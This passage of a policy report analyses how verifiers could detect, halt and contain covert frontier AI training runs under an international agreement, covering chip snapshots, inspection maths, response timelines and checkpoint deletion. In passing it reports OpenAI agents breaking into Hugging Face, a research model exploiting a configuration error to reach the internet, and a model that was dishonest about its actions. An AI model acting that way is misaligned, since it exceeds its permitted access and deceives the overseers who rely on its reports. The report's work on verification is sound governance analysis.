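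With a larger main cluster, each day of earlier detection delays the violator more, but the verifier has fewer days in which to act. OpenAI said that it used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If a violator with 100,000 H100s had to fall back on 2,000, each day of earlier detection would add 50 days to the time needed to finish the run, but the verifier would have only 29 days to find it. A halt could still delay the violator by at most about 1,450 days.

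The zero in the first table covers pretraining only. On 2,000 chips, post-training with 10% of the pretraining compute would take about 145 more days, and post-training with as much compute as pretraining would take about four more years.

### When the chips come back

A weaker response is to switch off the main cluster for a while and then return it. The violator then resumes from the last checkpoint at its original speed, so each day of earlier detection leaves it only one more day of work after the chips return.

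Whether earlier detection delays completion depends on whether the chips stay off until a fixed date or for a fixed period. If a run needs 145 days and the chips come back on day 200, a violator stopped on day 72 has 73 days of work left and finishes on day 273, while one stopped a day earlier finishes on day 274. If the chips instead stay off for 60 days, the violator finishes on day 205 whether the halt came on day 15 or day 120. Earlier detection then doesn't delay the finished model any further, but it does leave the violator with a weaker model during the pause.

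OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were voluntary and the company announced them, so they differ from a covert run in important ways. But they show what happens when a developer stops training and keeps its chips, staff and files.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while continuing smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

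The public statements leave it unclear how far that run had got. In August OpenAI called it "planned", which suggests it might not have begun, and in September the company wrote about restarting it. If the run hadn't begun, the episode shows only that the starting model survived the hold.

The pause did set the company back in other ways. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Many jobs had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to better-protected systems. None of the published accounts mentions OpenAI having to repeat training it had already completed.

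A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, tested its defences and repaired the weaknesses it found. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It barred internet access before resuming (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). This is fairly good evidence that a large developer can stop and restart reinforcement learning within days.

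OpenAI also kept most of its progress when it gave up on a model. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had followed instructions poorly in internal tests and had not been honest about its own actions. The company still planned to use the same base model (the pretrained network) for future generations of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, which drew on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI intended to find the cause of the problems and correct them with further reinforcement learning.

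Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). If GPT-6.2 uses the same base model, as the earlier plan suggests, OpenAI replaced the cancelled version without repeating the pretraining. Similarly, a violator forced to discard one post-trained model can make another from the pretrained network.

These cases suggest only that a pause by itself preserves the work already done. They don't test seizure, because nobody tried to take OpenAI's chips or delete its checkpoints. A government that demands a pause in a covert run should expect a similar result unless it also takes control of the chips or the copies.

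### What could make the delay longer or shorter

The figures for 2,000 chips assume that a chip at the new site does as much useful work as one in the original cluster. It could do slightly more, because smaller clusters lose less time to failures and to communication between chips. It would do less if the chips were older or the connections were slow. If the chips ran at 20% of peak instead of 40%, finishing a run halted on day 72 would take about 1,450 days.

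Training becomes much less efficient if the remaining chips are spread across many sites. In ordinary training, the copies of the model have to combine their adjustments after every update. For the violator's model, this means moving nearly 2 TB, which takes about 24 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. By comparison, the original cluster completes an update every 12 or 13 seconds if the reference run makes a million updates in 145 days. Some training methods let each site make many updates on its own before combining them with the others, which greatly reduces the traffic but usually produces a somewhat worse model for the same compute.

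Scher and Thiergart nevertheless warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Two such sites at full efficiency would give the violator half its original speed, enough to finish the second half of the reference run in about 145 days.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, has since examined training spread over many much smaller sites. The draft already forbade such training, but each site could stay below the registration limit of 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulator that estimates how well this training would work. Based on the results, MIRI expanded the definition of a cluster that parties must register to also include any with more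 than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and requires five times as many sites. If each unit of training costs nearly twice as much, a violator with a fixed budget needs nearly twice as long to finish. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and considers it highly unlikely to stay secret. The cost estimate is less certain than the arithmetic in the reference case, because the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has attempted.

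The other assumptions mostly make the verifier's position look better than it is. Over 720 days, a violator has plenty of time to buy or build more chips. If it starts with 2,000 H100s and adds ten a day, then after a halt on day 72 it finishes in about 375 days instead of 720.

Better algorithms have a similar effect. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given improvement halved every year, a violator with 2,000 chips throughout would finish the second half of the run in about 455 days. This estimate is a little optimistic for the violator, because some advances require a new network design, which means restarting training from random weights. Other advances, such as better data or settings, work on an existing checkpoint.

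| What happens after the halt | Time to finish, halt on day 15 | Time to finish, halt on day 72 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1,300 days | 720 days | 580 days |
| Ten chips added per day | 550 days | 375 days | 175 days |
| Compute needed halves each year | 655 days | 455 days | 200 days |
| Both | 405 days | 295 days | 110 days |

In the last row, discovering the run 57 days earlier delays its completion by only about 50 days, because the violator also restarts 57 days sooner. The tenfold benefit of early detection depends on the violator's capacity not growing for years. That is a reasonable assumption over a few months, but keeping capacity fixed for three or four years would require continued control of the chip supply and probably some limit on research.

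Under a fixed compute threshold, the same illustrative rate of progress limits what any halt can achieve. The compute needed to match the violator's planned model falls to a tenth in about 1,210 days. A party that obeyed the agreement could then match that model legally, with 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 1,300-day delay would last longer than the threshold keeps compliant parties from reaching the same capability.

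These figures measure the time to the planned model, and the violator may not want to wait for it. Running the partly trained network without further training takes about two dozen H100s to hold the 16-bit weights, and a few more for working memory. With 2,000 chips, a cool-down of the day-72 checkpoint would take about 80 days, and mid-training in the same proportion as in *ZGCM-1* would take another 100. The violator would then have a properly finished model about six months after the halt, trained with roughly six times the permitted compute.

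After a halt on day 15, the same two steps would take about 37 days in total, because the time each takes is proportional to the training already done. The violator would have a finished model much sooner, but it would have been trained with only about 1.25 times the permitted compute, and any party that obeyed the agreement could legally build a model nearly as good. This advantage of early detection doesn't depend on keeping the violator short of chips for years. But if the violator obtains more chips, it can still continue from the same checkpoint towards the full 10²⁶ FLOP.

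## What it takes to detect a run before it finishes

To halt a run on day 15, a verifier has to find it by then and be able to show that it breaks the agreement. How hard that is depends on where the violator has hidden the run. If it is on chips the verifier already knows about, a fairly exact solution exists in theory, but nobody has built it. If it is in a secret building, the verifier has to rely on satellite images, electricity records and informants. These can reveal a suspicious building but usually give little indication of how far a run inside it has progressed.

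### Finding a run on known chips

Shavit's 2023 design starts with a register of who owns each AI chip. Only a few factories can make such chips, so an international body could record each one there and follow it through later sales. Every registered chip would run firmware (built-in control software) that occasionally takes a snapshot by pausing the chip and copying the part of its memory that holds weights. In a large run, each chip holds only part of the network, so a snapshot captures only that part.

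The firmware takes snapshots at random moments, because a violator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand. The chip's owner keeps each snapshot, and the firmware stores a hash of it where the owner can't change it. The hash is a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone altered the snapshot. The verifier can later ask for the snapshot and check it against the hash.

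The verifier can't interpret a slice of weights by itself, so the owner must also keep a training record for each run. The record contains the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints saved along the way. When the owner says which run a snapshot came from, the verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from that run's record and repeats the training between them. If the results roughly match, and the recorded training leads to the slice in the snapshot, the verifier accepts the record and knows how much training the model had received when the chip took the snapshot.

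An owner could try to disable the firmware or hide the logs, so inspectors check a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral facility. They compare serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. Shavit assumes that a skilled state could defeat a chip's defences but could hardly avoid leaving physical damage. One chip with an incriminating snapshot or signs of tampering is enough to expose the run.

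The weakest part is the check on training records. Early versions relied on rules of thumb, and other researchers soon showed how to forge records that passed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper led by the research organisation RAND, still lists detecting such forgeries as an open problem. It is also hard to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until someone can do so reliably, Shavit would exempt some chips from the logging, and a violator could try to train on those.

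### The price of speed

Shavit calculates how many chips the inspectors must check:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- Tₘ is the length of that period in days, and also the longest acceptable delay between the end of a run and its discovery.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
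- H is the size of run to catch, in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform per day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.

The fraction H / (a × T × C) is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs. The expression 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ) is the chance that a chip in the run has taken at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. Their product is the chance that inspecting one chip exposes the run. The logarithms convert that chance into the number of chips to inspect for a detection probability of p, and Tₘ / T spreads the inspections over the length of the run.

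When that chance is small, log(1 − x) is almost equal to −x, and the equation becomes simpler:

chips inspected per year ≈ 365 × ln(1 / (1 − p)) × a × C / (H × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))

A violator gains little by spreading a run over more time. Using half as many chips for twice as long halves the chance that any one inspection succeeds, but it also gives inspectors twice as long to look. Shavit finds that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%.

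In one of his examples, an owner has 100,000 H100s and the forbidden run takes 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the reference run. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of discovery within 30 days of the run's end. The simplified formula gives 60 inspections a year, matching his published figure. The full equation gives 59 for a year-long run and 45 for a 30-day run that uses about half the chips. The table uses the simplified formula to show the effect of a smaller target and a shorter window.

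| Size of run to catch | Inspections per year, 30-day window | Inspections per year, 7-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 114 |
| A quarter of that | 241 | 454 |

A run a quarter of the size leaves a quarter as many traces, so inspectors have to check four times as many chips. The shorter window matters because only half the chips in a run take a snapshot within 7 days, compared with 95% within 30. If every chip took a snapshot once a day, the number of chips to check for the 7-day window would fall to 57 for the larger run and 229 for the smaller one. More of the burden would then fall on the developer, because each snapshot briefly stops a chip and may hold up the others working in step with it.

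For a single owner, the inspection workload is small. Even 454 inspections cover less than half a percent of the chips, and Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year. A worldwide system with a lower threshold needs far more people. He estimates that catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Catching runs a quarter as large, with a 7-day window, would take about 1,750.

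With these figures, inspectors are guaranteed to discover a run soon after it ends, but if they work continuously, they could well find it while it is still going. Suppose the violator in the reference case owns 100,000 registered H100s and uses 20,000 of them for the covert run, while the verifier spreads its inspections evenly over the year and checks each record immediately. A snapshot counts as proof only if the chip took it after the run crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP limit on day 15.

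| Inspections per year | Even chance of discovery by | 90% chance of discovery by |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | day 45 | day 95 |
| 241 | day 27 | day 41 |
| 764 | day 21 | day 27 |

The formula gives 764 inspections for a target of 10²⁵ FLOP and a 30-day window. At that rate the verifier would probably catch the reference run before it was a fifth complete. The run is easy to catch because it occupies a fifth of the owner's chips and far exceeds the limit. If shipping a chip and repeating part of the training took three weeks, every date in the table would be three weeks later, which would cancel some of the advantage of early detection.

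### Proof before the limit is crossed

In the table, inspectors cannot prove a violation before day 15, because until then the violator can still claim that it meant to stop in time. Even a genuine record of the forbidden run would not be enough proof on day 10.

Combining the lower monitoring target that Shavit suggests with rolling sampling of chips only partly solves this. If the target is a quarter of the legal limit, snapshots become relevant from about day 4 of the reference case. The verifier would then know about the run and how much compute it has used, and could return to the same chips as the total approached the limit. But if the agreement only sets a cap, the run is still legal and the verifier has no grounds to stop it.

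The violator could also hide how far a run has got by presenting it as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's weights. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce. He also suggests that developers commit in advance to their settings and the order of their training data, with the firmware storing a hash of the commitment. A complete list of training data fixes the length of the run, so inspectors who opened the commitment on day 10 would see that the plan went far beyond the limit. The method is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own attempts and nobody can list it beforehand.

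A duty to declare runs solves the problem more directly. The verifier then has to show only that a run was large enough to require a declaration and that nobody declared it, not that it exceeded the limit or was going to.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so an undeclared run caught at 10²³ FLOP is already a violation. It also removes the need to prove intent, because it presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorization and breaks its training limits is trying to build a superintelligence.

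Because the reference cluster would pass the reporting threshold within minutes, almost every snapshot of an undeclared run would count as proof. The 90% dates in the last table would move from days 95, 41 and 27 to days 80, 27 and 13. With 764 inspections a year, the verifier would probably have proof before the run reached the limit. The dates move by about two weeks because the cluster takes that long to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A violator with 5,000 chips takes 58 days, so a duty to declare would expose it to proof 58 days sooner.

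The verifier doesn't have to catch every run above the reporting threshold. To find 90% of undeclared 10²² FLOP runs among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 760,000 checks a year, or nearly eight per chip. A sensible verifier would set its number of inspections to catch much larger runs, though the low reporting threshold would still determine what each snapshot proves.

A violator might declare a small run as cover for a large one, so the draft requires a declaration to include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The international body can also ask for checkpoints during the run, and can order a pause if they show worrying abilities. Written approval must come from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Another version of the draft, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, treats 30 days without a reply as approval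 unless the body asks for more time. That is easier on developers, but overworked staff could let a dangerous run through by missing the deadline.

The EU's two-week notification rule is weaker because it requires notice but not permission. If the violator in the reference case decided the run's size on day 0, its notice would be due by day 14, one day before the run crossed the threshold. With 100,000 chips, the run would cross on day 3 and be about half finished when the notice was due. Most developers decide on a run's size well before they start, so the real deadline would usually be earlier. But the verifier would have to show when the provider knew the run would cross the threshold, perhaps from budgets or chip reservations. The European Commission can also classify a model that nobody reported, but only after finding out about it. A rule that forbids training until inspectors approve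 it suits early detection better, and the verifier wouldn't have to prove when the provider knew.

### False alarms

A verifier who wants early warning has to look more often and act on weaker signs, and both produce more false alarms. Some false alarms in snapshot checks occur because small hardware differences add up, so two repetitions of the same training never match perfectly. Inspectors must allow enough mismatch for honest developers to pass, but not so much that forgeries pass too. If each inspection had a 1% chance of wrongly failing an honest owner, that owner would fail about once every 20 months with 60 inspections a year, and four or five times a year with 454. A developer who has lost a training record would also look like one who is hiding something.

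Searches for secret sites are harder, because buildings with ordinary uses vastly outnumber those hiding a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines normally show the same steady, heavy use of electricity, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

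Suppose one site in a group of 1,000 hides a covert run, and a test detects the run 90% of the time but also flags 2% of the innocent sites. One round of testing would flag about 20 innocent sites, so a flagged site would have only about a 4% chance of hiding the run. Testing every week would find the run sooner, but it would also flag more innocent sites unless the false alarms kept occurring at the same ones.

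A verifier could add a second test, with the same error rates but based on different evidence, and act only when both tests flag a site. It should then expect fewer than one innocent site among its suspects, and the chance that a suspect is guilty would rise to about two-thirds. The second test takes time, though, and it misses a tenth of the guilty sites that the first one flags. A verifier that can't wait could send inspectors after only one test flags a site, provided the agreement makes such visits routine enough that an innocent host doesn't take one as an accusation.

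### What closer checks expose

A training record contains most of what an AI developer wants to protect, including its data, its methods and the model itself. In Shavit's proposal, the developer therefore hands over only hashes of the record at first. When the verifier wants to check a stretch of training, the developer loads the real files onto a neutral cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster repeats that stretch and reports only whether the check succeeded.

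Checks during a run involve models that the company hasn't released and perhaps hasn't announced, so a leak would do more damage. Earlier detection also requires more inspections, which affect more developers. Inspectors can't tell from a slice of weights whether it came from a large or small run, so Shavit's design requires records for every run on an inspected chip, however small.

Developers must keep their records until inspectors have examined them. If the reference run saved one full checkpoint a day, it would accumulate about 1,800 terabytes by day 145. Frequent checks during the run would let the developer delete much of this sooner.

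The draft by Scher and colleagues lets staff of the international body examine training data, which could include medical or classified records, but only under supervision and with a log of what they open. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. The draft also lets the body share information about declared runs with the United States and China, so each can check for itself. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps this information from other parties unless the body finds a violation. Sharing gives more governments a chance to notice a problem early, but a company would have good reason to fear its plans reaching foreign rivals.

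If the checks become too intrusive, governments may refuse to sign an agreement or may stop cooperating. Shavit points out that developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs far more readily than a 20% increase, and that very strict verification in past arms control may have made countries less likely to comply.

### What other evidence shows about timing

The snapshot system covers only registered chips that carry the logging firmware. Other kinds of evidence can cover secret sites or chips without that firmware.

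| Evidence | Earliest possible sign | What it shows about progress | Usable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, before the run | Almost nothing | Yes, for sites with about 10,000 H100s or more that nobody has disguised |
| Electricity records | A rise in demand on day 0 | The most compute the run could have used | Yes, if the electricity company cooperates |
| Network and power monitoring inside a known site | The first hours of training | An estimate of the compute used | Not yet reliable against a determined state |
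| Snapshots with training records | The first days | The compute used by the time of each snapshot | No |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Planning, before the run | Whatever the person knows | Yes, but nobody can rely on them |

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a site with 10,000 H100s could fit on 2,000 square metres but would use about 10 megawatts and need large cooling towers. Buildings that small rarely have such towers. In a small test, an automatic classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The reference cluster, at about 20 megawatts, is large enough to notice, but a fallback site with 2,000 chips would have cooling much like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

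The violator may also hide the cooling or place the cluster inside an ordinary factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out with full confidence. They estimate that roughly a million AI chips have no known owner, enough for fifty clusters like the one in the reference case.

Once a verifier has found a site, its electricity use shows roughly how many chips it could hold and when they started working, but not what they are doing. The reference cluster could perform 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day at its theoretical peak. A record of 72 days at full load would be consistent with a training run of up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or with no training at all if the site was serving an existing model to customers. Inspectors would have to go inside to learn which. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence agencies could locate large data centres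 within days or weeks, which is quick enough to find the site during a 145-day run but not necessarily during a 29-day one.

Monitoring inside a known site is more informative. Current training methods move far more data between chips than running a finished model does, so a sudden rise in that traffic suggests training has begun. Scher and colleagues mention connecting chips with slow cables, so that they can run models but can't train them efficiently. Power meters can also help inspectors estimate how much work the chips have done and compare it with what the operator declared.

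That comparison is only as good as the inspectors' knowledge of how efficiently the declared work should run. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can estimate their efficiency, as a share of peak performance, only to within five percentage points. The unexplained work could then reach 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If the violator could put all of it into a covert run, the run would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in 23 days without showing up clearly in the accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists better estimates of efficiency as a research need.

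According to the same paper, a capable state is likely to find ways around monitoring devices, both inside and outside the chips, until much more research is done. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that ideal security features in the chips would take two to five years to develop, and said in 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since. They would therefore start by stationing inspectors permanently on site and switching off any chips whose use nobody could verify. This needs little new technology, but it works only at sites where the verifier knows there are chips.

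People can reveal things that sensors can't, such as a violator's plans. An engineer on the project may know the intended size of the run before it starts, and later how far it has progressed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and ready to set up, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

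The chance that an insider reports the run depends heavily on loyalty. As a rough calculation, suppose 100 people know about the reference run and each has a 1% chance per month of reporting it, independently of the others. The verifier then has about a 91% chance of hearing by day 72. If each person's monthly chance is 0.1%, the verifier's chance falls to 21% by day 72 and 38% by day 145. A violator would choose trusted people and watch them closely, so the lower figures are probably more realistic for a state project. The verifier also can't control when someone comes forward, whereas it can detect a run on registered chips earlier by inspecting more of them.

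## What the response must stop, secure and do in time

When a covert run comes to light, the violator has so far lost only its secrecy. Its chips keep training until someone stops them, and its checkpoints remain useful after that. The American strategist Fred Iklé made the same point about arms control in general in *After Detection—What?* (1961), writing that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). Whether the violator gains depends on the political and military consequences. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) still called this the fundamental question about compliance.

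*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists four kinds of consequence. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the situation it would have been in without the agreement, or go further. Restoring that situation makes little sense under an AI agreement, because the injured country would have to start a huge training run of its own. To preserve the agreement, a response has to take chips, files or time away from the violator.

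### The steps and the time they take

The response to a discovery can be divided into six steps. No government has published a timetable for them, so the one below only illustrates how they could take 60 days.

| Step | What completes it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Evidence that would convince other governments | 14 |
| Attribute | Knowledge of who ordered the run and who controls the site | 7 |
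| Decide | Agreement among governments on a response | 35 |
| Stop the chips | An end to training at the site | 4 |
| Secure the checkpoints | Control of every copy that inspectors can find | The same 4 |
| Prevent resumption | Nothing; this step has no end | From then on |

Attribution affects how long the other steps take. If a company trained the model without its government's knowledge, the government can send police to the building the same day. If the government ordered the run, it will probably dispute the evidence and delay inspectors.

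To stop a run before it finishes, detection time plus response time must be shorter than the run. The reference run lasts about 145 days, so a 60-day response requires discovery by about day 85. Discovery that late would stop the chips just as the run ends, so the latest useful day of discovery depends on how much of the run the verifier hopes to prevent.

| Aim | Latest discovery, 7-day response | Latest discovery, 30-day response | Latest discovery, 60-day response |
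|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the 10²⁵ FLOP limit (day 15) | day 8 | 15 days before the start | 45 days before the start |
| Stop at the halfway point (day 72) | day 65 | day 42 | day 12 |
| Stop before the planned end (day 145) | day 138 | day 115 | day 85 |

With 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days, so a 60-day response comes too late unless the verifier discovers the project a month before training begins.

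This budget doesn't cover checkpoints already copied elsewhere. If the violator copied a checkpoint to another site on day 40, stopping the main cluster on day 72 doesn't affect that copy. A quick response limits how much training the newest checkpoint gets, but it can't recover older ones that have already been moved.

### Shortening the response

Deciding how to respond is the longest step in the illustration, and governments could do much of that work before anyone cheats. If settling the response in advance cut the decision from 35 days to 5, it would deny the violator about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the permitted total.

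Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

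Those steps take about six days, during which the reference cluster performs 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or four times the amount at which the draft bans a run. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's own decision, which is harder to speed up. The Council's only members at first are the United States and China, and it can order an inspection only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

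The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible sites, one round of testing flagged about 20 innocent ones. If they were all in the same country, inspecting them would use up the year's allowance.

A fair procedure also warns the violator, and five days' notice of a complaint is more than enough time to copy a checkpoint. The draft lets officials watch the site during the final 24 hours before an inspection and search people and vehicles that leave it, but it doesn't mention the site's data connections, through which a full checkpoint could leave within hours.

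Scher and colleagues list hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the preparations that could begin now. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could carry the first notice of a suspected run, but a complaint also needs a rule that the run has broken, a duty to reply and a deadline. No agreement in force between the two countries forbids a run like the one in the reference case.

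A verifier could also stop the chips first and resolve any dispute afterwards. The draft's switch-off rule works this way at declared sites. It applies to chips whose use nobody can verify, and it doesn't require proof of a violation.

The cost of halting the cluster on a false suspicion seems tolerable. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the reference cluster's chips would cost about $625 million. If the chips last four years, a week of idleness wastes about $3 million of hardware. The other parties could repay that amount, though an owner with customers waiting would lose more.

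Remote shutdown could be faster still. The draft mentions chips that the Council can disable from a distance, and its commentary suggests that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters. These would stop a known cluster within minutes. They would not work on a secret cluster built from older chips, so somebody would still have to reach the building and get inside.

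### What each measure takes away

| Measure | What the violator loses | What the violator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Order to halt | Any claim that further training is legal | Chips, checkpoints and the choice to disobey |
| Power cut | Training time and the work since the last checkpoint | Chips, checkpoints and perhaps generators |
| Custody or removal of chips | The computing capacity of those chips | Other chips and any copies elsewhere |
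| Erasure of storage | The copies on those devices | Copies on all other devices |
| Inspection for copies | The copies that inspectors find | The copies they miss |
| Restrictions on remaining chips | The ability to train quickly on chips that inspectors know about | Often the ability to run the checkpoint |
| Sanctions | Money, imports and foreign partners, over months | Everything it already has |

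An order to halt is the quickest measure when the violator is a company and the order comes from its own government. If the violator is a government, the order mainly makes later steps easier to justify, because that government can no longer credibly call continued training a misunderstanding.

Cutting the power stops the training, but staff can still carry the drives out if nobody guards the building. Inspectors therefore need to reach the storage at the same moment the power goes off. Many data centres also have their own generators, so disconnecting the site from the grid may not be enough to stop the training.

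Taking custody of the chips does more lasting damage. The reference cluster would fill about 2,500 servers of eight chips each, which is a large load but not an unusual one for a freight company. Inspectors could also leave the servers in place under guard, or remove only the equipment that connects them. The violator would find it hard to replace the chips if other states track the production and sale of new ones, as the draft requires. How long the loss delays the violator depends on how many other chips it has, and the section on copying gives the formula.

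Many restrictions on the remaining chips, such as slow cables between them, are meant to prevent the training of new models while letting people use existing ones. A violator with a half-trained checkpoint can therefore still run it on the restricted chips.

The violator may not even need a monitored site to run the checkpoint. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory between them. The violator's 16-bit weights, at 1,820 gigabytes, wouldn't fit. But developers often round weights to 8 bits before running a model, usually with little loss of quality. That would shrink the file to 910 gigabytes, and the violator could then run the model on the unmonitored chips, though it couldn't finish the training on so few.

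Sanctions are the slowest measure. They can make a second attempt more expensive and deter foreign suppliers, but a 145-day run could easily end before they had much effect. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

Inspectors can establish that a particular drive no longer holds a checkpoint, for example by filling it with random numbers, which nobody can compress. They send a 20 TB drive 20 TB of these numbers, then ask for a fingerprint calculated from all of them. They choose the details of the calculation only after the drive is full, so the violator can't prepare the answer and discard the numbers. A correct answer shows that the drive has stored everything they sent and has no room left for the checkpoint. At 10 gigabits per second, filling a drive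 this size takes about four and a half hours.

This test works only if inspectors know the drive's true capacity, and solid-state drives have some spare memory that ordinary commands don't reach. If inspectors have doubts, they can shred the drive. If the violator encrypted its files, deleting the key makes them unreadable at once. But a typical key is 32 bytes long and fits on a slip of paper, so inspectors would have to prove that no copy survives.

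Inspectors have no comparable test for a drive they have never seen. The 16-bit weights would fit on a few small drives in a coat pocket. The violator could also have sent them out over the network without attracting attention, since sending 2 TB over 72 days takes an average of 2.6 megabits per second, less than many video streams. At a secret site, only the people who broke the agreement could have kept complete records of what left the building.

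Even a successful search leaves doubt about whether every copy has been found. Suppose the violator made five copies, and inspectors have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They then have a 59% chance of finding all five, and even then they can't be sure there was no sixth. They might also fail to recognize a copy, since a well-encrypted file looks the same as random data. Interviewing the engineers separately would probably reveal more than a physical search, especially if those who tell the truth can expect protection, but engineers can only report the copies they know about.

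Erasure also destroys evidence. The checkpoints and training records show how much compute the run used, and other governments may want to check this before they agree to sanctions or stronger measures. The verifier may also want to test what the model can do. If the verifier deletes the files on the first day, the violator can later claim that the run was small or that it was training a weather forecasting model.

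Keeping a copy of the original weights would also let inspectors compare them with a suspicious model and perhaps recognise it as a descendant. A hash, the short fingerprint used in snapshot checks, can't do this because it identifies only exact duplicates of a file, and even slight further training changes the file.

Keeping a copy is also risky, because the verifier then holds the model the agreement was meant to prevent, and somebody might steal it. A compromise is to test the checkpoint at the site, record hashes, repeat a sample of the training and then erase everything except one encrypted copy that two governments can open only together. This could take days or weeks, but the chips can be off in the meantime, so it needn't lengthen the run.

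### The halt rule in the draft treaty

Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that discovers a run above the thresholds must report it to the treaty's technical body and halt it, and the run may resume only with that body's approval. This rule suits a government that finds an illegal run at a company on its own territory. The draft leaves the question of how a party could halt a run in another country mostly to its articles on disputes and on the use of force.

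Requiring approval to resume training prevents the violator from waiting until attention moves on and then restarting. It also allows an honest developer to resume instead of starting over, for example if it exceeded a threshold by miscounting its FLOP or if its medical model qualifies for an exemption.

None of the draft's fifteen articles covers what happens to the weights of the halted run, so the violator doesn't have to delete them, hand them over or declare where the copies are. The rules for hardware are stricter. Even a broken AI chip counts as a working one until officials have certified its destruction. The Council can order a violator to give up hardware and accept extra restrictions on its AI activities. Perhaps it could demand the weights as one of those restrictions, but only by consensus.

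Because of this silence, a violator could claim that a little fine-tuning of its checkpoint, below the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP, was a new run rather than a continuation of the old one. For the reference model, 10²² FLOP would cover about 1.8 billion tokens, probably enough to teach it to follow instructions. The technical body could reject this reading, but the text doesn't settle the question.

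The draft protects whistleblowers who report violations of the agreement or other activities that could lead to human extinction. If keeping an old checkpoint isn't itself a violation, an engineer who reports a hidden copy can't be sure of being protected.

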